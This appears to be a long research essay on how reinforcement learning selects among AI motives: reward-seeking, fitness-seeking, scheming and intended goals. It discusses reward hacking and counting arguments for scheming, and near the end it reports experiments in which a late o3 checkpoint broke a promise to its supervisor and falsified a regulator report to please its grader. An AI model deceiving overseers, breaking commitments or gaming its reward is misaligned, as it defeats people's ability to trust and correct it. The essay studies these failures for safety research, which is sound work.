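Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *IR3* using only samples of a model's answers from before and after training. They gave another network five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model, and taught it to pick out the trained model's answer. To do this well, the network has to give higher scores to answers that training made more probable. Its scores therefore approximate the log-ratio in the formula, apart from a constant for each prompt.

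To check the method, they applied it to models whose training rewards they knew. Across five reward functions, the correlation between the reconstructed and true rankings of answers was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. The reconstructed and true rewards gave the higher score to the same answer in 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained the starting model again using the reconstructed reward. GPT-4 chose the new model's answers over the original trained model's 46% to 49% of the time, so the two were of nearly equal quality.

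Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can lead to the same policy, and say they need only one that explains the change in behaviour. They wanted to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward, such as a bias towards long answers. They split the reconstructed reward into features and looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of hacked answers. This requires roughly 100 to 500 known examples, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

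Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, studied models with 135 million to 410 million parameters that they had trained to write less toxic text. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of texts, one written before training and one after, and looked for a reward that scored the later text higher. Many rewards do this, so they narrowed them down by giving extra weight to pairs that their current candidate ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. A model trained on the resulting reward had a toxicity rate of about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard method and 4% for the true reward.

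Patel and colleagues also prove that fewer rewards fit if we require a wider gap between the scores of the two texts in each such pair. But the remaining rewards may not be closer to the true one, because this requirement excludes the true reward if it gives the two texts in a pair almost the same score.

Patel and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real problem. The versions of the method that found difficult pairs without toxicity labels scored highest on F1, a standard measure of classifier performance, but their distances from the true reward were 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the standard methods. Only the versions that used labels came closer than the standard methods, at 0.63 and 0.67. Patel and colleagues write that a label-free version came closest to the true reward, but in the figures they report, the label-free versions were the furthest from it. A reward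 can therefore be better at predicting which text came from the trained model and still be a worse account of why training changed the model.

### What training rewarded and what the model pursues

Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what training rewarded. In CoinRun, training rewarded reaching the coin, but the agent learned to go right.

If we applied the formula to levels with the coin moved, comparing the trained agent with an untrained one, the log-ratio would be high for moving right but not especially high for moving toward the coin. However, we can set $R=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ for any trained model, and its policy will be exactly optimal for $R$. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for whatever the agent does, this reward always fits, so the fit is no evidence that the model pursues it.

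We have an independent reason to treat the log-ratio as a reward on the training levels, because we know that the developers trained the agent with a reward there. They gave no reward on the altered levels, so the log-ratio there only describes how the agent's behaviour changed.

### Which motives would have scored well?

We can also start with the reward and ask which motives would have led to it. The behavioural selection model is based on this idea, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses it to study the risks from different motives. The model treats a network as a collection of patterns of computation that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A motive is a pattern that predicts which actions would bring about a certain result and favours them. This definition is meant to help predict behaviour, and doesn't assume that the network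 has a separate part for each motive.

Consider an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a grader. We can draw the consequences of its actions as a chain:

$$\text{actions}\to\text{tests and grader's score}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence after release}\to\text{later results}$$

"Influence after release" means the motive still affects what the model does once people are using it. A motive aimed at any point on the chain can gain this influence, provided the actions it causes also lead to reward.

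Suppose there are ten tests, each worth a point, but one is faulty and rejects correct code. The grader gives five points to a report that sounds certain and four to one that admits a doubt. A capable model might then score as follows:

| What the model wants | How it behaves in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | Writes special code to pass the faulty test and sounds certain | 15 |
| To keep its influence after release | The same, because low-scoring patterns lose influence | 15 |
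| As many paperclips as possible, years from now | The same, because it needs influence to make paperclips | 15 |
| To pass every test and to please the grader | The same, for two separate reasons | 15 |
| To give users correct code and an honest report | Fails the faulty test and admits a doubt | 13 |
| To write as little code as possible | Passes two tests and gets one point from the grader | 3 |

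Redwood Research calls the models in the first two rows fitness-seekers, because they want influence after release or something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward. The paperclip model is a schemer. It performs well in training only because that will help it achieve something else later. The model in the fourth row has a mixture of motives, which can include simple habits as well as goals, as long as together they produce high-scoring behaviour.

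One fitness-seeker might want a high reward for the whole coding task, while another cares only about the credit that training gives to its current action. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, as it usually does for language models, every action gets credit for the same reward and the two models behave identically. Redwood Research thinks the second model might be less likely to take over, because it could hardly do so with a single action.

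These motives earn equal reward only if the model is good at pursuing them. According to *Physics of RL*, a reward-seeker can be sure of scoring well only if it is intelligent enough, can work out what the reward function favours, and doesn't lose points for the extra reasoning. A schemer may also lose reward if it wrongly thinks nobody is watching and tries to sabotage something during training.

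Training can also weaken a motive when the model becomes more capable. Suppose a model's motive is to get a high number in the file that records its rewards. As long as it can raise that number only by passing tests and pleasing the grader, it scores 15. If it learns to edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, it may stop writing good code, and training will then weaken the motive.

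The intended motive scores 13 because the reward is flawed. If the developers repaired the faulty test and taught the grader to value honesty, the intended motive would score 15 as well. They could also tell the model during training that it may exploit the tests, a technique called inoculation prompting. A model that wanted to follow instructions could then exploit the tests too and get the points. Either change would raise the intended motive's score, but neither alone would rule out the other motives.

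Developers also test models and decide which to release. This can help distinguish between some objectives that training favours equally, because a reward-seeker will take a reward even when doing so reveals its motive. A schemer, or a model that wants influence after release, will give up the reward to avoid being caught. Redwood Research therefore warns that if developers remove every reward-seeker they notice, they could be left with models whose motives are harder to detect.

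### How much does training change the odds?

The formula for the best policy shows how much a difference in score matters. Count the motive behind an answer as part of the answer, and let $P(m)$ be the share of answers that come from motive $m$. If the answers from motives $m_1$ and $m_2$ always score $R_1$ and $R_2$, then at the optimum

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(m_1)}{P_{\text{after}}(m_2)}=\exp\left(\frac{R_1-R_2}{\beta}\right)\times\frac{P_{\text{before}}(m_1)}{P_{\text{before}}(m_2)}.$$

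This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with a difference in reward in place of the evidence. If two motives score the same, the exponential is 1 and the odds between them don't change. In the coding example with $\beta=1$, this is true of the reward-seeker and the paperclip schemer. The odds of the minimal-code motive against the reward-seeker fall by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, so training almost rules it out. The odds of the intended motive against the reward-seeker fall by a factor of only $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the intended motive started 20 times as common as reward-seeking, it would still be 2.7 times as common at the end.

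Without the penalty for drift, training may change the odds between two patterns even when they earn equal rewards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies a simple training rule that raises each pattern's strength in proportion to how common the pattern already is, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two patterns each earn a reward of 1 and produce 30% and 10% of the answers, while the remaining answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so each pattern's reward exceeds it by 0.6. In a step of size 1, the common pattern gains $0.3\times0.6=0.18$ in strength and the rare one gains 0.06. The odds between them start at 3 to 1, rise to $3e^{0.12}$ to 1, or about 3.4 to 1, and keep rising as training continues.

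If the two patterns start out equally common, which one prevails can depend on chance. Each training step uses a limited sample of answers, and whichever pattern happens to appear more often in the early samples gains an advantage. Geodesic also simulated an aligned motive and a misaligned one that produced identical behaviour in training. The training curves were the same whichever motive was more common at the start, but the resulting models behaved differently in new situations. The simulations had only three options, and Geodesic says they don't prove that language models learn in the same way.

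The odds rule also compares only motives that the model tries out. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer. They rewarded it only for correct answers, whether or not these matched the suggestion. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests.

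If half the suggestions are right, a model that always follows them scores 50%, while one that does the arithmetic perfectly scores 100%. The small model still learned to follow suggestions, presumably because it was bad at arithmetic and following them was better than guessing among four options. Someone who knew only the reward might have ruled out a model that follows wrong suggestions, because doing the arithmetic would have scored higher.

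Soubki and colleagues tracked this change with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer follows the suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the share of answers that follow suggestions is

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

where the covariance measures how strongly $\omega$ and $s$ go together. If half the answers follow the suggestion, and training makes each of those 1.2 times as probable and all others 0.8 times as probable, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The same equation holds whether the developers rewarded the trait or it merely accompanied something they rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

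All this applies only to motives that affect behaviour in training. If nobody offers a billion dollars during training, a model that would betray its users only for that sum earns the same reward as one that never would.

### Does a model learn to want reward?

Some researchers argue that a model trained with reward needn't want reward, because reward only strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its habits of finding rubbish and putting it away. If it later discovers that the button controls the reward, it needn't want to press it, because nothing in its training has made it care about the button. It may even have a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons and it would then stop putting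 rubbish away.

Natural selection, for example, favoured people who left many descendants, but few people make that their main aim. They want things like food, sex and friendship, which tended to go along with having descendants.

This is a good argument against assuming that training produces a reward-seeker. It is also consistent with the behavioural selection model, in which a robot that wants tidy rooms can score as well as one that wants reward, because training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always leads to reward. The argument shows that other motives can score well, but it doesn't by itself rule out reward-seeking.

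In 2022, one reason for thinking reward-seeking unlikely was that an agent would acquire other goals early in training, before it understood what reward was. This doesn't hold for language models, which have read about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. They can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen that thinking if it leads to higher reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about how it was being graded as its training went on.

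Such reasoning still doesn't show that a model's objective is reward for its own sake. When a model writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward", the phrase may refer only to doing the task well, or the model may need the reward for some other purpose. Exploiting a faulty test doesn't show this either, because a model whose objective was just to pass tests would do the same.

### Motives that selection doesn't explain

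Selection also depends on the order of events in training. Suppose a model tries a crude way of cheating early in training, gets caught and stops cheating altogether. It may never discover a subtler method that would have earned more reward. Developers who knew only the final reward function might expect it to cheat. To see why it doesn't, they would need to know what it tried and when.

A model might also change its own motives by reflecting on them. It could notice that two of its aims conflict and give one up, or decide that a habit from training serves no purpose. Proponents of the behavioural selection model accept that it leaves out this kind of reflection, which could be the main source of an advanced AI's motives.

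Natural selection helps to explain why people enjoy eating, but we need to know about someone's religion to understand why they fast. An AI that remembers past tasks, exchanges ideas with other copies of itself or keeps learning after release could also acquire motives that its original training never rewarded. It could even acquire a motive that would have scored badly in training, so developers can't use the training record alone to rule out such a motive permanently.

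## Do assumptions about what training favours single out one motive?

In the coding example, a model seeking reward, one seeking lasting influence and one seeking paperclips all scored 15, so the scores don't show which motive to expect. Training might still produce one kind of motive more often than another, either because there are more motives of that kind or because they are simpler, spread faster during training or fit the training data better.

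### Counting the goals that score well

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023):

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as reward or the task its developers intended.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now will help it get what it wants later.
3. So there are more schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
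4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The last step needs an assumption about how likely training is to produce each goal. Suppose a million possible goals would make a model scheme and only one would make it behave well for the right reason. Let $w_s$ be the weight of each scheming goal, meaning its relative chance of emerging from training, and let $w_g$ be the weight of the good one. Then

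$$P(\text{schemer})=\frac{10^6\,w_s}{10^6\,w_s+w_g}.$$

If the weights are equal, the model is almost certainly a schemer, but if the good goal has a billion times the weight of each scheming goal, the probability of a schemer is about 0.1%.

The count also depends on how finely we divide up the goals. We could treat "as many paperclips as possible" as one goal, or list red paperclips and blue paperclips separately. Lengthening the list has no effect on training, so each entry must get less weight as we add more, and we can't work out how much less by counting.

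Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks fail to generalise. If a network sorts images into ten categories, there are $10^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 new images, and only one is entirely correct. Nearly all the others get about 10% right, so someone who gave every labelling equal weight would expect a trained network to do no better than chance, but real networks do far better. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a slot for a goal, which training fills as if at random. They think goals are patterns in a system's behaviour, a view close to Dennett's.

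This is a good objection to giving every possibility equal weight, but it doesn't show that schemers have a low weight. The image sorter generalises to new images of the kind it trained on. A paperclip schemer would also do well on new coding tasks of a familiar kind, and the CoinRun agent got through new levels competently while ignoring the coin. To infer from successful generalisation that scheming is unlikely, we have to assume that whatever stops networks from labelling images at random also steers them away from scheming, and that assumption needs its own argument.

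Carlsmith had already said in 2023 that he preferred a "hazy" version of the argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a schemer to score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have further reason to think training avoids them. The only assumption is that we don't know the weights well enough to dismiss schemers. This version is more defensible, but we can't use it to judge whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

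In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith added that they had left out arguments about the path training takes. For example, a model might pick up an unintended goal early and realise later that scoring well would protect it. That argument doesn't involve counting, but it needs an assumption about what models tend to learn first.

### Short, simple or easy to learn

Many researchers think networks generalise because training favours simple solutions. People also use simplicity to argue that models seek reward, since "get a high reward" is one short goal that covers every task. Redwood Research considers other fitness-seekers comparably plausible, so even if the argument works, it supports a family of motives rather than reward-seeking alone. As with Swinburne's argument about God, we also need to know which kind of simplicity the argument relies on, and there are at least three.

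A solution has a short description if a short computer program can produce it. For example, a panel might have 50 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in a fixed group of 25 are on. This rule has a short description, but flipping any switch in the group changes whether the lamp is lit, and networks trained in the usual way generally fail to learn such rules from examples. So training doesn't favour solutions just because they have short descriptions.

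A function is simple if its outputs follow a regular pattern, however long or short the procedure that computes them. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this kind of simplicity in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They repeatedly gave a small network random parameters and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were $2^{128}$ possible functions, but simple ones came up enormously more often than complex ones. This helps to explain why the count of image labellings is misleading. It gives every function equal weight, although most settings of the parameters produce regular functions.

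A solution is easy to learn if training can reach it early, through small adjustments from the network's starting point. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learning to fit a curve learn its gradual variations before its rapid ones.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a similar order in an agent trained by reward to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally it went straight for the cheese. Its regret fell and a measure of its complexity rose, both in steps.

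The second policy resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of going right. In this maze it was only a stage in training, because the cheese was often outside the corner and the agent could get more reward by going to it. If the cheese had always been in the corner, the third policy would have brought no more reward than the second, and the agent would not have had this reason to switch.

The complexity measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings fit the data about equally well. The theory describes an idealised learner that applies Bayes's rule to every possible setting. After $n$ examples, this learner roughly prefers whichever group of similar settings has the lowest value of

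$$F=nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is the average error and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, is lower for simpler solutions. The odds between two groups are about $e$ to the power of the difference in $F$. If two solutions have the same error and their learning coefficients are 10 and 12, a million examples give odds of about $10^{12}$ to 1 in favour of the simpler one. But if the more complex solution reduces the average error by more than about 0.00003, the learner prefers that one.

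If real training worked like this, and we could measure $\lambda$ for each motive, we might be able to use simplicity to decide between motives that earn equal reward. But developers train a network by adjusting a single set of parameters step by step, so the result can also depend on the starting parameters and how long training lasts.

We also don't know which motive would be simplest inside a language model. "Make paperclips" is short, but a schemer has to keep working out why writing good code will lead to paperclips. An intended motive such as honesty may take long to define from scratch but be easy to build from concepts the model already has. If two motives would lead to the same actions in every situation, models with those motives compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions can't distinguish them. A preference for short descriptions doesn't solve this problem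 either, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for planners and rewards.

### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in reward-seeking while OpenAI trained o3, and they suggest that training on graded results is the main cause. A model that keeps track of what the grader rewards can reliably score well under almost any reward function, whereas a model that relies on rules specific to one kind of task has to learn new ones for the next.

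*Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about wanting reward and those where it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability of the first kind. Let $a$ be the success rate when the model reasons about reward, and $b$ the success rate when it relies on what the post calls local skill. If success earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

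$$\bar R=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

A small rise in $p$ adds reward in proportion to $a-b$, while small rises in $a$ and $b$ add reward in proportion to $p$ and $1-p$ respectively. So training encourages reward-seeking as long as reward-seeking has the higher success rate, but it improves each way of working only in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose reward-seeking succeeds 80% of the time and local skill 40%, but the model seeks reward in only 1% of attempts. The 40-point gap leads training to make reward-seeking more common, but the model gets 99 times as much practice at local skill. If local skill catches up before reward-seeking has become much more common, the gap closes and reward-seeking stays rare. In a single environment, then, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a big enough advantage, or if the model gets better at it quickly enough for it to overtake local skill.

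More environments change the speeds. Suppose there are $N$ environments, and progress in each one carries over to every other at a fraction $c$ of its full effect. If the transfers simply add up, as the toy model assumes, the speed of learning becomes

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}=\alpha\,[1+(N-1)\,c],$$

where $\alpha$ is the speed in one environment. Reward-seeking and local skill can have different values of $c$. If they are 0.5 and 0.05, then with 101 environments reward-seeking spreads 51 times as fast as before and local skill improves only 6 times as fast. A motive that would have lost the race in one environment may now win it.

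The post's main prediction is therefore that reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out less probable, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. The result also held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and similar environments shared more. It required reward-seeking to give an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as local skill.

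The result depends largely on those two conditions. The toy model also assumes that skill gained at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about reward, which the post calls probably unrealistic. Dropping this assumption could make reward-seeking easier to reach, since a reward-seeker could then draw on that skill. One reader objects, however, that if reward-seeking only builds on existing skill, it may not be worth the extra effort, and improving the skill directly would work better.

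Another assumption is that training covers all the environments at once. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives. The network may become a generalist, learn a separate policy for each environment, or keep replacing one strategy with another. The result depends on how easily the network can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to share machinery between them. A network that can easily recognise each environment may therefore need no general motive, however many environments there are.

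Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't single out reward-seeking, because the same equations apply to anything that helps in many environments and transfers well between them. Arithmetic has both properties, as another reader noted, but it isn't reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* says that much of its discussion could equally describe power-seeking. A sincere wish to do what the user asked might also transfer well, if the rewards were accurate enough to reinforce it. Varied environments favour general motives over narrow habits, but we need further facts about skill and transfer to choose among the general motives.

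The post proposes testing the model on small language models trained to have a known skill gap and a known starting rate of reward-seeking. Researchers could first train them in single environments and measure how much carries over, then check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller initial advantage when training combines environments. The post argues against starting with existing large training runs because researchers couldn't examine each assumption separately.

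### Measuring why a trait spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The paper reports tests of the framework on a range of training pipelines and models.

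The equation that Soubki and colleagues borrowed from evolutionary biology shows what this kind of accounting can and can't do. In full, it has two terms:

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

As before, $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability, and $s$ is how strongly the answer shows the trait. The first term measures how far training shifts probability towards answers with the trait. The second accounts for any change in $s$ for the same answer, $\Delta s$. If we can judge the trait from the text alone, the second term is zero, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model writes it.

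Soubki and colleagues tried this on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded quality but never the trait. The trait spread when it tended to occur in better answers and declined when it tended to occur in worse ones, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that none of the answers showed couldn't spread.

The equation is exact, but to use it we need $\omega$, which we know only after the training step. We can then work out how a trait spread in a run we have measured. To forecast another run, we need to know how $\omega$ will depend on the starting model, the reward and the data.

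Motives are also harder to score than flattery, because a schemer and a well-meaning model may write the same answer, and any score based on the text would then be the same for both. We would have to score something inside the network, and then the second term matters, because training may change how the network represents the motive. When Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features, they avoided this problem by training only the layers after the one they measured, which developers can't do if they train the whole network.

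### How the starting model affects the result

In the simple training rule that Geodesic studies, a pattern gains strength in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If two motives earn the same reward, training can therefore favour the one that starts out more common. A more common motive can even gain strength faster than one that earns more. Geodesic gives the example of a model whose honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, while cheating always works. If the model begins with 30% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 69% attempts that earn nothing, the average reward is 0.25. In a step of size 1, the honest pattern gains $0.3\times0.55=0.165$ in strength and the cheating pattern gains $0.01\times0.75=0.0075$, so the model learns to be honest first.

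That advantage doesn't last. Once the model makes 99% honest attempts and 1% cheating ones, the average reward is 0.802. The cheating pattern then gains about 0.002 per step, and the honest pattern loses as much. With enough training, cheating replaces honesty. To predict the result, a developer would need to know the starting rates and when training would stop. When the simulation sampled few answers, some runs that should have stayed honest happened to include cheating early and then converged on it.

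Geodesic suggests one way that training might favour good motives over scheming even when both lead to the same answer. A schemer has some chance of defecting, so a scheming motive may produce the rewarded answer slightly less reliably than a sincere one. The sincere motive could then grow relative to the scheming one, even from a much lower starting point. This argument would not apply to a schemer that never defected during training.

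There is some evidence that these dynamics occur in language models. Geodesic reports that Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) built starting models that mixed several patterns of behaviour, and found that reinforcement learning changed them much as we would expect from the toy model. But the researchers had put the patterns there deliberately, so we can't learn from the experiment which motives ordinary models have when reinforcement learning begins.

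The tasks an agent learned earlier can also affect its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 training histories, each made up of one or more tasks learned in sequence, and tested the agents' behaviour in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Their results suggest that salient features, the ones that stand out to the agent, are an important influence on that behaviour. To apply this to a language model, we would need to know which features stand out to it, and they may not be the ones that stand out to us.

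Chance alone can produce large differences between training runs when the reward only weakly constrains the model. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. One model ended up praising the universe, another talked like a party loyalist, and another gave its own drafts full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a fixed reward would have allowed much less variety. Still, where different motives would earn the same reward, even complete knowledge of the starting model and data may let us predict only a range of possible results.

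### What the training data teach

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI alignment depends on understanding how patterns in the data become structure inside a network. Developers rarely write that structure directly. They choose texts, examples, tasks and human judgements, and on this view training turns these into internal machinery that determines how the model generalises. The paper calls for a mathematical theory of this connection, but it doesn't measure which motives a particular set of data produces.

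The idea fits the CoinRun results. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of training levels, going right no longer earned as much as getting the coin, and the agent's behaviour changed. In singular learning theory, these levels would raise the error $L$ of the simple policy of going right. Such data can break a tie between two objectives only if the objectives call for different actions somewhere in the data.

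In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026), OpenAI reported a more ambitious attempt to shape a model through its training data. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and rewarded models for traits including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction). They wanted to know whether better behaviour would carry over to situations unlike those in training, and found broad improvements on several alignment-related benchmarks.

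Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce this with open models and their own data, because OpenAI's were not public. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 answers in all. The model improved in areas left out of its training and on general alignment benchmarks. It also became more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

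These results are good evidence against the explanation that the models learned only narrow habits suited to the training questions, but much weaker evidence about whether the models care about honesty or about reward. Suppose we start by assigning a probability of one third to each of narrow habits, good motives and reward-seeking. If narrow habits would produce such broad improvement with probability 0.1, and each of the others with probability 0.9, then the probability of narrow habits falls to about 5%. The other two each rise to about 47%, so they remain equally likely.

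A reward-seeker would have good reason to behave well in new areas. After thousands of examples in which graders rewarded truthfulness about medicine, it would probably guess that they also reward truthfulness about law. It might act on that guess even where it sees no grader. *Physics of RL* allows that a reward-seeker could behave perfectly well in unfamiliar situations if it asked itself what a good grader would reward there. A model could likewise resist a harmful persona either out of concern for people or because it expects a grader to mark it down.

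The numbers would change if we had evidence that reward-seekers generalise less well than models with good motives. For example, a reward-seeker might do worse where it can't predict what the grader will reward. But a broad benchmark average mixes such cases with many where the right answer is obviously the one that gets rewarded. We would need to pick out cases where the model believes the two differ.

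Developers vary their scenarios so that a model will learn truthfulness in general instead of a rule about medical questions. But if the prediction about variety in *Physics of RL* is right, that variety could also help reward-seeking. Which motive gains more depends on how accurately the graders reward truthfulness, how common each motive was at the start, and how well each one transfers, none of which the benchmark scores measure directly.

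### What we would have to know about inductive bias

Let $g$ stand for everything the developers know about how they trained a model, including the starting model, data, reward and algorithm. If two motives would produce the same behaviour throughout training, then the odds between them after we have seen all that behaviour are

$$\frac{P(m_1\mid g)}{P(m_2\mid g)}.$$

These odds describe the inductive bias of that way of training. For the objective to be strictly identifiable from the training record, one motive would need a probability of 1. A developer could settle for less, such as odds of 19 to 1, which would justify 95% confidence, though that may be too little for a model with wide powers.

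To single out one motive, we would have to define the motives by some difference in what the model would do in a new situation or after a change to its parameters, so that splitting paperclips into red and blue couldn't alter the answer. We would also need to know how often training of this kind produces each motive. Knowing that training favours simple functions or general strategies isn't enough, because several rival motives may be simple and general. If the evidence came from small models, we would also need some reason to think the same frequencies hold for the large one.

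The inductive bias would also have to favour one motive strongly. If we knew that identical training produces reward-seekers in 60% of runs and well-meaning models in 40%, we would know everything about the bias and still be unsure which motive a particular model had.

Carlsmith's more practical aim in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) is to control a model's motives well enough that it won't go rogue even where it could succeed. His first step is to make sure that the model follows instructions where failure would be safe. We would still have to infer that it will follow them in dangerous cases too. If we knew that training favoured instruction-following over every rival motive that would make the model act differently in those cases, that would support the inference, even if we couldn't say exactly what the model wanted.

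To measure such a bias, researchers could train many models in the same way and count how many acquired each motive. But they couldn't identify a model's motive from its behaviour in training, because the motives in question all produce the same behaviour there. They would need another method, first checked on models whose motives they already know.

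## Can experiments tell apart motives that training could not?

Hume's observer had only one world to study and couldn't experiment on its maker. Researchers can change what an AI model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. They can also build other models with chosen objectives and study them. Motives that would have earned equal reward in training may lead to different actions in these experiments.

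### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Suppose a reward-seeker and a model that cares about the developers' wishes both came to believe that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developers wanted. The reward-seeker would do what the grader rewarded, and the other model would do what the developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues based their experiment on this difference.

The simplest way to create the belief would be to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but the model might not believe the description, or might take it as a sign that it was being tested. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers that take an invented claim for granted, and the researchers finetune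 (further train) the model they are studying to predict this text. If the method works, the model treats the claim as true without having to read it in a prompt.

The experiment goes like this:

1. Choose two authorities, such as the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and a choice with two options, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code.
2. Finetune one copy of the model on documents saying that the grader wants double quotation marks and the leadership wants single ones. Finetune another copy on documents that say the reverse.
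3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use double quotation marks.

Let $f$ be one option and $\neg f$ the other. Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy chooses $f$ after learning that the grader wants $f$ and the developers want $\neg f$. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the developers, and zero if it ignores both.

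The documents have to describe both authorities and show them in open conflict, because a model that reads about only one may assume that the other agrees. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The training had rewarded only capability, and the model had received no safety training.

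In one task, the model needed a restricted editing tool to finish its work. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
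| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests didn't pass, wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead anyway. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report to a regulator, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one.

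The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed its behaviour little, as we would expect if the model already assumed this. The larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

A percentage near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to that limit, so the researchers usually compare log-odds. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does going from 90% to 96.4%, so both are equal changes in log-odds. In the promise task, the gap in log-odds is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the checkpoints' different starting percentages don't fully explain the difference between the two gaps.

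The researchers also tested three choices of coding style that have no right answer. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, setting every pair of four authorities against each other: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the late checkpoint favoured the grader more strongly than the early one did, whichever authority opposed it. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, we would expect them to respond more strongly to those authorities too. The shift towards the grader was clear for short programming problems, but results were mixed for longer exercises and for tasks that included a moral dilemma.

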